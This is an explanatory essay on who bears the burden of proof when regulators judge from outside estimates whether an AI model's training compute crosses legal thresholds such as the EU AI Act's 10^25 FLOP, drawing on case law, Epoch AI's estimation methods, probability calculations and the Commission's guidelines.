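# Who must prove that an AI model crosses a legal threshold when the evidence is an outside estimate

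## What has to be proved, by whom, and how surely

Some AI laws, including those in the European Union and some US states, place extra duties on a developer once the computation used to train its model passes a set amount, called a compute threshold. The developer knows whether its model passes the threshold because it ran the training. Everyone else usually has only an estimate, which can be far off. If the developer doesn't disclose the figure, a regulator or court has to decide based on an estimate, and the result may depend less on the number than on who has to prove what, and how surely.

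Model M is an invented example. Its developer has published no figure for training compute and answers no questions about it. The legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs on decimal numbers). A research group without access to the developer's records estimates that M used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, but says the figure could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. The true number could therefore be as low as 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the threshold, or as high as 2 × 10^26, twenty times the threshold.

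M is probably over the line, but the exact probability depends on what "tenfold either way" means. Suppose the group is 90% sure that the truth lies in that range, and suppose its errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so that an estimate ten times too high is as likely as one ten times too low. A factor of ten is one unit on that scale and equals 1.645 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.61 units. The line is at half the estimate, which is 0.30 units lower, or about half a standard deviation. The chance that M is over the line is then 69%. This calculation uses no information about M except the estimate. If most models of M's kind are far below the line, 69% is too high.

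### Why laws count computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one NVIDIA A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 operations takes about 53,000 chips running for one week, or about 4,400 running for twelve weeks.

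Lawmakers care about training compute because they worry about what a model can do, and capability is hard to measure, especially before the model exists. Larger training runs have fairly regularly produced more capable models. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that a developer can estimate it before training starts, and that a developer who cuts it to stay under the line will generally end up with a weaker model. In *Recital 111*, as published on the AI Act Service Desk, the EU's legislators call training compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

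The approximation has since become rougher. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points to capability gained after training, when a developer lets a model reason for longer, samples many answers or puts the model in a loop with tools and memory. Ansari still thinks a training threshold is useful for a first screening, though no longer sufficient by itself, and Heim and Koessler wanted it only as a first filter. Ansari's criticism is about what the threshold measures, and fixing that would not help M's regulator, who would have the same trouble with a threshold that tracked danger perfectly.

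Heim and Koessler count external verification by the firms that supply computing power among the strengths of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that, in practice, the regimes it surveys, including the EU's, rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of verifying them. Both can be right, because someone could check M's total even though no one has the job of doing so.

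### Two burdens under one name

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a point at all. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if doubt remains.

The difference decided the U.S. Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). Andrew Ondecko had mined coal for 31 years and claimed disability benefits for black lung disease. Michael Santoro had hurt his back and neck at work, developed nerve cancer and died, and his widow claimed that the injury had caused his death. In each case the evidence on the two sides was equally strong, and the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule gave tied cases to the claimant.

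The Court struck the rule down by six votes to three. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on federal agency procedure, provides that "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof". The majority read those words to mean the burden of persuasion. Ondecko and Santoro's widow were asking for an order, so they had to lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. Justice Souter, in dissent, thought that Congress had meant only the burden of production. He had some good support in the committee reports of the time, which explain the phrase as a burden of "coming forward" with evidence. The majority replied that this reading would let every agency choose for itself who loses a tie, when the statute was meant to make the rules uniform.

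Suppose a US agency considers M under the same rule. The agency wants to impose duties on the developer, so the agency is the proponent and loses if the evidence balances exactly. The burden of production is much easier to meet, and a reasoned estimate that puts M at twice the threshold probably meets it. In discussing people who apply to an agency for a licence, the majority said that once the party with the burden of persuasion has made a prima facie case (one good enough to win if nobody answers it) from credible evidence, that case "must either be rebutted or accepted as true". By the same reasoning, M's developer could lose by staying silent, even though it never had to prove anything.

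The statute's rule applies "except as otherwise provided by statute", so a legislature can put the burden of persuasion on developers. The burden can also fall on different parties for different points in the same case. Under an arrangement the Court left standing, a worker who complains of being fired for union activity must first persuade the labour board that hostility to the union contributed to the firing. The employer must then persuade the board that it would have fired the worker anyway.

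### How sure is sure enough

A burden of persuasion means little without a standard of proof, which is how sure the decision-maker must be before treating a fact as proved. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how strongly a state must prove that someone needs to be in a mental hospital before committing them indefinitely. The Court said that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides and indicates how much the decision matters.

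American law has three main standards of proof. In an ordinary civil dispute over money, the plaintiff needs a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not, and the parties share the risk of error about equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because society has chosen to bear nearly all of that risk. Courts use a middle standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, for matters such as fraud accusations and deportation. The Supreme Court chose this standard for civil commitment in Addington, reasoning that a wrongful commitment injures the patient much more than a wrongful release harms the state. The Court attached no percentages to the three standards and admitted that nobody had studied whether jurors can tell them apart.

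The Court also had a practical reason for not requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt. Psychiatry is uncertain, and a state that had to prove a diagnosis to that standard might never succeed. That reasoning doesn't carry over to compute estimates, even though they are uncertain too. The Court was contrasting diagnosis with "specific, knowable facts", and M's training compute is exactly that kind of fact, which the developer could easily look up. The poor evidence is therefore a better reason to make the developer produce its records than to let the regulator meet a lower standard of proof.

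The default standard of proof in hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act is preponderance of the evidence, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the black lung case. A 69% probability that M crosses the threshold meets that standard. It would very likely fall short of "clear and convincing" evidence, and certainly of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

EU law has a useful body of merger cases, in which the European Commission decides whether two firms may combine and the EU courts review its decision. In 2001 the Commission prohibited Tetra Laval, which makes carton packaging, from buying Sidel, which makes equipment for plastic bottles. It feared that Tetra Laval would use its strength in cartons to gain power in the other market. The lower EU court annulled the prohibition. The Commission appealed, arguing that the court had demanded too much evidence, and lost in 2005. Quack, Ehlermann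 and colleagues (2005), whose law firm had represented Tetra Laval, quote the main passages of the judgment in *Antitrust and Competition Law Update*. Courts must check whether the Commission's evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. The quality of the evidence is especially important when the chain from cause to effect is long and hard to make out, as it was here. Agence Europe (2005) reported that the Court of Justice endorsed the lower court's explanation of why the Commission's evidence was "insufficient, incomplete, insignificant, inconsistent".

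In *CK Telecoms* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the Commission has to show that a merger is "more likely than not" to harm competition. It rejected the stricter test applied in 2020 by the lower court, by then called the General Court, which had required the Commission to show a "strong probability" of harm when it blocked a merger between the British mobile operators Three and O2. *The General Court must rule once more* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, explains that merger control involves prediction, which rules out a particularly high standard. VBB's *CK Telecoms* (2023), a law firm's note on the case, reconciles the judgment with *Tetra Laval* by explaining that neither demands on the quality of the evidence nor the complexity of the theory change the standard of proof. In Chillin'Competition's *Case‑376/20 P, CK Telecoms* (2023),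 Pablo Ibáñez Colomo also finds no departure from *Tetra Laval*, and notes that the same standard applies whether the Commission clears a merger or prohibits it.

So the Commission would face two separate tests if it relied on the estimate of M. The first is whether 69% is enough, which it is under the "more likely than not" standard. The second is whether the estimate is reliable enough for anyone to believe the 69%. If the research group guessed the number of chips from a press photograph, the estimate could pass the first test and fail the second.

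It is uncertain how far the merger cases apply to AI. The Court of Justice refused a high standard of proof because the Commission was forecasting, whereas M's training run is over. A court might ask for more certainty about a past event, or it might keep "more likely than not". How sure a developer must be about its own model before it has to notify the Commission is also unsettled. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a report from the Commission's research centre, call for more clarity about what counts as "reasonable certainty" that a model exceeds the threshold.

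### What a presumption does and leaves undone

A presumption is a rule that once someone has shown one fact (the basic fact), the decision-maker treats a second fact (the presumed fact) as true unless the other side rebuts it.

Ondecko's claim involved a presumption. Under the Department's regulations, if a miner had black lung disease and had worked in the mines for at least ten years, the law presumed that the mines had caused the disease. Ondecko had worked there for at least thirty. But he had to establish that he had the disease, that it had totally disabled him, and that it came from his work. The presumption covered only the third element, and the judge had needed the tie-breaking rule to find the other two. Once the Court removed that rule, the presumption could not help Ondecko, because he had not proved that he had the disease, which was part of the basic fact.

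The AI Act's threshold also works through a presumption. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) quotes Article 51(2), under which a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The compute is the basic fact and the capabilities are the presumed fact. An outside estimate of M's compute is evidence about the basic fact, and the presumption does not help the regulator prove that M exceeds the threshold.

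The basic fact also has a legal definition, which an estimate may not match. According to the AI Act Service Desk text, the EU's total includes the computation used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data. If the research group estimated only M's main training run, its figure is lower than the legal total, even if it is accurate for that run.

A legislature could write a different presumption, under which a credible outside estimate above the threshold is enough to presume that the model's compute is above it. M's developer would then have to respond or lose. Depending on the strength of the presumption, the developer might only have to produce some contrary evidence, which would reopen the dispute, or it might bear the whole burden of persuasion.

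### Deriving the point at which to act

*Addington* ties the standard of proof to the harm that each kind of mistake does, and a little algebra makes the connection exact. Let *p* be the probability that M is over the line. Let *R* be the cost of wrongly regulating a model that is under it, and *E* the cost of wrongly exempting a model that is over it. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the regulator acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *R*. If it leaves M alone, the expected cost is *p* × *E*. Acting is the better choice when

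(1 − *p*) × *R* < *p* × *E*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *p*\* = *R* / (*R* + *E*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, *p*\* is 1/2, which is the preponderance standard. If wrongly exempting a model is three times as bad as wrongly regulating one, *p*\* is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. For an estimate with the same tenfold error, the bell curve that gave 69% for M also gives the smallest estimate that would justify acting at each *p*\*.

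| Relative cost of the two mistakes | *p*\* | Smallest estimate that justifies acting | Model M, at 69% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly regulating costs three times as much | 75% | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP | Exempt |
| Equal | 50% | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Regulated |
| Wrongly exempting costs three times as much | 25% | 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP | Regulated |
| Wrongly exempting costs nine times as much | 10% | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | Regulated |

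None of the three American standards of proof is below 50%, so a regulator who bears the burden of persuasion can never act on a 25% probability that M is over the line. Moving the burden to the developer changes the outcome only in exact ties if the developer must show by a preponderance that M is under the line. To let the regulator act at 25%, the law must also raise the standard, requiring the developer to show with 75% confidence that M is under the line.

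Heim and Koessler list the duties of a provider whose model is over the EU line: notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model against theft and attack. For a real model, *R* is the harm from imposing these duties needlessly. There is a good argument that *R* is small, because a developer whose model is under the line can correct the mistake by showing its records. In *Addington*, the Court was similarly more willing to accept some risk of wrongful commitment because doctors and family would have later chances to correct it. But the records may contain trade secrets, and a small firm may find even a brief period of needless duties expensive.

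*E* is harder to estimate because it depends on how much harm the duties prevent, and Heim and Koessler concede that the risk from models at any given level of compute is highly uncertain. Ansari's point about capability after training also matters here, but it could move *p*\* either way. If compute is a poor guide to danger, exempting a model just over the line may do little harm, and regulating one just under it may do some good. Both mistakes then do less harm, and the effect on *p*\* depends on which harm shrinks more.

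The formula also assumes that the regulator has only two choices. A regulator with the power to order the developer to disclose its records has a third, which usually does less harm than either mistake. Once the regulator has the true figure, *p* is close to 0 or 1, so there is little need to argue about *p*\*. That argument is worth having when the developer refuses to disclose its records or no law requires it to.

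## Outside estimates of training compute and what their error bars mean

When a developer won't disclose a model's training compute, outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, has the largest public collection of these estimates, in a database that covers more than 3,000 AI models. *Estimation*, the institute's account of its methods, describes three ways to estimate undisclosed compute.

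### Three ways to reach a figure

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, by each chip's peak speed, and by the utilisation, meaning the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch illustrates it with ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 2,500 NVIDIA V100 chips in one day. Epoch had to guess the rest. It assumed 16-bit arithmetic, at which a V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second, and a utilisation of 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

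2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25 × 10^14) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

Guessing utilisation adds little error to the estimate. Epoch gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, give 20–60%. Other inputs can be much more uncertain. Suppose an outsider could be wrong by a factor of four about the number of chips, two about the training time, two about the speed of the number format and 1.7 about utilisation. If all four errors pointed the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 27, but that is unlikely. If the errors are independent, the squares of their logarithms add, and the combined error is about a factor of six, mostly from the chip count.

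The parameter method counts the arithmetic that the model's design requires. Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The total is therefore

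training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues accounted for details that the formula ignores, such as very long training texts, and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. Meta used 16,384 NVIDIA H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, they would need 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is consistent with the two to four months that the largest models usually take to train.

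Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. An outsider who knows the total parameter count but not the fraction used can easily produce an estimate several times too high.

If neither the hardware nor the design is public, Epoch estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each benchmark (a standard test for AI models), Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using other models whose compute it knows. It then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the model's score, and takes the median of these estimates across benchmarks. Epoch doesn't apply this method to "reasoning" models, which use extra computation while answering, because that raises their scores without any extra training.

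To test the benchmark method, Epoch AI set aside models with known training compute and estimated their compute without using the known figures. The seven estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is good for a method that needs no inside information. But four of them were above 10^25 FLOP, and two of those four were for models that had used less. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP and was estimated at 1.5 × 10^25. A Llama 3 model that used 6.3 × 10^24 was estimated at 2.0 × 10^25, the same estimate as Model M's. Seven is a tiny sample, and the errors near the threshold may have been due to chance. There is reason to expect more of them, though, because Epoch expects the method to overestimate newer models as developers learn to get better scores from less compute.

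Developers' statements occasionally allow another check. Epoch puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, mainly from secondhand reports about OpenAI's chips and training time. The start-up Inflection later said that its Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 by Epoch's estimate. But Inflection had already reported 1.0 × 10^25 for the model's weaker predecessor. Epoch assumed that the newer model had used at least as much, and entered 1.0 × 10^25 for it as well. If that's right, GPT-4 used at least 2.5 × 10^25, and Epoch's estimate for it is a little low. The two GPT-4 figures are close, which supports the estimate, but Epoch's reasonable assumption also moved Inflection-2.5 from just under the 10^25 threshold to exactly on it.

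### What the grades cover

Epoch grades each record "confident", "likely" or "speculative", and each grade stands for a 90% interval. A confident figure should be within a factor of 3 of the true value, a likely one within a factor of 10 and a speculative one within a factor of about 31. A record is usually graded confident if only the utilisation had to be guessed. Epoch uses MedBERT, a medical language model, to show how a record drops to likely. The model trained for a week on a single chip, but its developers left out details of the arithmetic that could change the total fourfold. Epoch's example of a speculative record is GPT-4.

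Epoch AI also mentions developers who disclose only that training took "months" or used "trillions" of data points, descriptions that fit a very wide range of models.

Epoch's grades are fairly coarse judgements of how uncertain the inputs are. Each grade describes the least certain of three entries: compute, parameters and dataset size. A model with a solid compute figure can therefore have a poor grade because its parameter count is unknown. Anyone relying on an estimate in a legal dispute would need Epoch's notes on that model as well as the grade.

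### How many models are over the line

In mid-2025 Epoch listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it believed were below but couldn't confidently rule out. It labelled nine of the 33 high-precision, fourteen low-precision and ten speculative. Eight of the speculative entries had no compute figure. Epoch included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Veo 3, for example, because of how well they performed and how much hardware their developers had. Only two models had figures above 10^26, the threshold in some US laws: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

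These counts are now well out of date. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 10 notable models above 10^26 by 2026, around 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 above 10^25. They warn that these are not counts of regulated models, since some models will never reach the EU or US market and companies that modify existing models may also have duties. The largest training run known to Epoch AI in a 2026 summary was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26. If the forecasts are roughly right, regulators will have far more models to investigate and more reason to rely on estimates.

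### From an estimate to a probability

The bell curve that gave M a 69% chance of being over the line can also be calculated for Epoch's other grades. Its standard deviation is 0.29 units for a confident estimate, 0.61 for a likely one and 0.91 for a speculative one. M's estimate is therefore above the line by slightly more than one standard deviation if it is graded confident, half of one if likely and a third of one if speculative.

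| Grade | Chance of being over 10^25 if the estimate is 2 × 10^25 | Smallest estimate for a 25% chance | For 50% | For 75% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (3 times) | 85% | 6.4 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely (10 times) | 69% | 3.9 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Speculative (31 times) | 63% | 2.4 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The 50% column is the same for every grade because the calculation treats the estimate as the midpoint of the possible values, with half the probability above it. If the law requires only that M be more likely than not to be over the threshold, the width of the error bars doesn't matter, and a speculative estimate slightly above 10^25 meets the standard just as a confident one would.

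At other standards of proof, the width of the error bars matters. If the regulator must be 75% or 95% sure that a model crosses the threshold, wide error bars protect the developer, who therefore benefits from publishing less. If the regulator may act when it is only 25% sure, as the *p*\* formula sometimes allows, wide error bars bring more models under the law, so a developer well below the threshold has a good reason to publish its compute figure.

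Epoch's mid-2025 list gives a training compute figure for 25 models, of which 23 are above 10^25 and two are exactly on it. If the list's precision labels correspond to the three grades, 14 of the models are at least 75% likely to be over 10^25, but only four are at least 95% likely: Grok-3, Llama 3.1, Llama 4 Behemoth (which Meta was still training) and, just barely, Grok-2. None of the OpenAI, Google or Anthropic models on the list reaches 95%.

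### What can go wrong with the calculation

The estimate may be the average of the possible values rather than their midpoint. On an ordinary scale, a tenfold error in either direction moves an estimate much further up than down, so the average is about 2.7 times the midpoint. If the researchers reported the average for M, the midpoint is 7.5 × 10^24, and the chance that M is over the threshold falls from 69% to 42%.

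The errors may also be biased in one direction. In Epoch's test of the benchmark method, the seven estimates were too high by a factor of about 1.4 on average (the geometric mean). Correcting M's estimate by that much would lower the 69% to about 60%. But Epoch's main compute figure leaves out fine-tuning, which the EU's legal definition counts, so it can be too low for the legal test.

Prior knowledge of how common models of each size are matters more. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only about a tenth as many were on its list of models above 10^25. Small models are so much more common that an estimate of 2 × 10^25 is more likely to be an overestimate of a smaller model than an underestimate of a bigger one. If the number of models falls steadily between 10^23 and 10^25, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining prior knowledge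 with new evidence, lowers the probability that M is above 10^25 from 69% to about 42%. The probability would fall only from 85% to 76% for a confident estimate, but from 63% to about 25% for a speculative one. So the width of the error bars does matter under "more likely than not" once the decision-maker accounts for how rare large models are.

This correction is easy to misuse. If M comes from one of the few companies that regularly train very large models, it should be compared with that company's other models, and the probability may well go up. If the researchers already considered how much compute similar models usually need, the correction counts that knowledge twice.

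Finally, Epoch looked for candidates among developers with a lot of hardware and among models with high benchmark scores, rather than choosing models at random. A model that scores unusually well with little compute is more likely to attract attention, and the benchmark method will overestimate its compute for the same reason. Epoch also can't list models that nobody has announced, and its projections cover only "notable" models, which were fewer than half of the 324.

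### Guard bands

Engineers have a similar problem when they decide whether a machine part is the right size, because no measuring tool is exact. They often use a guard band, a margin between the limit and the measurement at which they will act. JCGM 106 (2012), a guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, gives the example of a police radar whose readings have a standard uncertainty of 2%. If the speed limit is 100 km/h and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding before they issue a fine, they need a reading of about 107 km/h.

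ISO 14253-1, an international standard for inspecting manufactured parts, by default counts measurement uncertainty against whoever is trying to prove something. A supplier who wants to prove that a part meets the specification needs a measurement inside the limit by at least the margin of uncertainty, called a guard band, and a customer who wants to prove that it fails needs one outside the limit by at least the same margin. If the measurement is closer to the limit than that, neither can prove its case.

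If an estimate could be off by a factor of ten, a regulator would need one of at least 10^26 to prove that M is over the threshold, and a developer relying on the same kind of estimate would need one of at most 10^24 to prove that M is under it. Whoever has the burden of proof loses if the estimate falls between those figures, and M's estimate is in the middle of that range. If the estimate could be off by at most 30%, the margin that the Commission allows in providers' own estimates, the range would shrink to roughly 8 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25.

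The rule works well in a factory because both sides can measure the part, and whoever has to prove something benefits from measuring more carefully. M's regulator can't do much to improve its estimate without the developer's records. A guard band that counts against the regulator therefore rewards the developer for withholding those records, while one that counts against the developer gives it a reason to disclose them.

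### Does a typical training run prove anything about this one?

Even a high probability may not count as proof. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), Betty Smith sued after a bus forced her car into a parked vehicle. She couldn't identify the bus, but Rapid Transit had the only franchise to run a bus line on that street, and its timetable had buses running around that time. Massachusetts's highest court agreed with the trial judge that the case should not go to the jury. Private or chartered buses could also have used the street. The court accepted that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" Smith's claim, but it wanted evidence that could produce an actual belief that the bus was Rapid Transit's.

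M's developer could make the same objection to a speculative estimate. If the researchers started from what its rivals usually spend and how many chips it owns, their estimate describes a typical training run, and M's may not have been typical. For example, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP. But Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 had used less compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on improving the model after its initial training. Epoch's mid-2025 figure for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is about right, the estimate based on the trend was too high by a factor of more than fifteen.

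A company's total computing power is also a weak guide to the compute used to train a model. Epoch AI found that final training runs took up a minority of the computing budget for research and development at three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the total capacity of five leading developers, but those developers also use that capacity for research and for serving customers.

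One reply to the objection is that all evidence is ultimately statistical. Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that even an eyewitness is useful only because eyewitnesses are usually right. Most people still feel a difference between statistics and eyewitness testimony. The psychologist Gary Wells (1992) asked people to judge a bus accident. He told some that one company ran 80% of the buses on the road, and others that a witness who was right 80% of the time had identified that company's bus. Both groups thought the company about equally likely to be responsible, but those told about the witness were much more willing to make it pay.

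Philosophers have proposed tests for this difference. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), looks for a causal connection between the evidence and the fact. Rapid Transit's franchise lacks one, because the company would have had it whichever bus hit Smith's car. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false. Both tests separate good compute estimates from bad ones quite well. If M had used a quarter as much compute, its developer would have needed fewer chips or less time, and its benchmark scores would probably have been lower. An estimate from those facts is evidence about M, even though the conversion to FLOP relies on other models. An estimate from the developer's wealth or its rivals' habits fails the tests, because those would have been the same. The eight models that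 Epoch listed without a figure are a mixed case, because Epoch considered both their performance and their developers' hardware.

Another reply draws on David Kaye's *The Paradox of the Gatecrasher* (1979), which argued that a plaintiff who offers only statistics invites the suspicion that better evidence would have hurt her case. For M, the suspicion falls on the developer, who has the better evidence and won't show it. This seems the best answer to the objection, but it works only while the developer stays silent. Even a speculative estimate can justify requiring the developer to respond. Once the developer has produced credible records, general facts about other companies' training runs should count for very little.

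### Checking the developer's own figure

A regulator that obtains the developer's figure must still decide whether to believe it. Erben and colleagues recommend asking for both a hardware estimate and a parameter estimate. They would rely mainly on the hardware estimate, which is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design. The two methods give similar results when all the details are available, and they usually agree to within a factor of two even when some inputs are guesses. A gap of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that the developer had broken the rules. The regulator could also make a third estimate by calculating the hours of chip use from the electricity consumed.

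These checks detect inconsistency better than dishonesty. Suppose that M used 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but its developer adjusted the inputs so that both methods gave 8 × 10^24. The two figures would agree, and an outside estimate that could be off by a factor of ten couldn't refute them, because they are only five times too low.

Erben and colleagues also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. That could expose a false figure, but it would also cast suspicion on efficient developers. In Epoch's test, the benchmark method estimated DeepSeek-v2's compute at 4.6 times the true figure, so an accurate declaration would have looked like a serious understatement.

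Cloud companies are a more independent source when the developer rents its chips. They already record how many chips each customer uses, and for how long, for billing and monitoring. Those records can set an upper limit on the size of a training run, although a developer could split the work among several cloud companies. For undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues consider requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, mapping large computing clusters, and protecting whistleblowers.

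The EU would have trouble demanding cloud records directly, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore raise the possibility that the developer could voluntarily ask its cloud company for the records and submit them as proof of compliance. If M is below the threshold, its developer could use these records to answer the outside estimate without revealing the model's design.

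## The EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act relies on providers, the firms that develop AI models and place them on the EU market, to calculate their own training compute and report it if it is high enough. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. According to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the office could start enforcing them only on 2 August 2026. Much of the procedure is therefore untested.

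The rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks well. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test for whether a model qualifies, which is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The 10^25 threshold concerns the general-purpose models that count as having "systemic risk", whose providers have extra duties. The guidelines explain how the Commission reads the Act and will enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively.

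### When a provider comes forward

Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The compute presumption applies to the first condition. The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page.

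According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will reach it. The second case matters more in practice, because large training runs take a lot of planning and the Commission expects providers to estimate the total compute before the main run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider should notify the Commission then, giving the estimate to two significant figures and explaining the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold sends no notification but should keep monitoring the model's compute. The Commission therefore can't tell from the lack of a notification whether a provider has a small model or is hiding a large one.

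When a provider notifies the European Commission, it can also argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. This would usually mean showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. Paragraph 34 of the Commission's guidelines puts the "burden of adducing evidence" against the presumption on the provider, which is a burden of production. Article 52(3) is stricter. The Commission must reject poorly substantiated arguments if the provider "was not able to demonstrate" that its model presents no systemic risk, which sounds like a burden of persuasion.

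Under paragraph 37, the Commission will also ask whether the provider has offered "sufficiently substantiated arguments manifestly calling into question this presumption". This test echoes one that an EU court applied to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, under another law. Read literally, it is odd because the provider only has to raise a doubt, but the doubt has to be obvious. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the provider probably loses under any of these wordings.

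The provider should support its arguments with actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, parameter count and training data, details that outside researchers usually lack. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better chance than one whose model used 2 × 10^26. Promising to make the model safer doesn't help, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage systemic risk rather than a reason to deny that the risk exists.

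Under paragraph 41, the provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it notifies the provider. This stops providers from filing weak arguments to gain time. But a provider with a good case must also carry out the duties until they are lifted, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. Complying during that wait is part of *R*, the cost of wrongly regulating a model.

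### Designation, fines and the list

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk without waiting for its provider to notify it. Paragraph 45 distinguishes two cases. In the first, the Commission concludes from the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. In the second, the model already met the condition in Article 51 and the provider failed to notify the Commission. The Commission can then fine the provider under Article 101, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

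Which case the Commission tries to prove matters a lot to M's developer, because the duties begin at different times. After an Annex XIII designation, they begin when the Commission informs the provider. A provider that failed to notify had them from the moment its model met the condition, so it may also have breached them for months.

A provider the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Article 52(5) doesn't give this option to a provider designated for failing to notify. Under the Act's wording, a provider also exercises its right to rebut the presumption "with its notification". A provider that never notified might be able to send a late notification with its arguments attached, but the text doesn't make this clear.

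Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The provision sets no date for the first list and doesn't require the list to include compute figures. It is unclear whether the Commission has published a list or designated any model.

### The 30% margin

In paragraph 123, the Commission lets providers use any method to estimate training compute, as long as the result is accurate to within 30% "in the providers' best judgement". The 30% is a share of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the highest true value within the margin is

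1.3 × (9 × 10^24) = 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is over the threshold. The lowest is 0.7 × (9 × 10^24) = 6.3 × 10^24.

| Provider's own estimate | True value if the estimate is within 30% | Does the provider notify? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25 | Yes |
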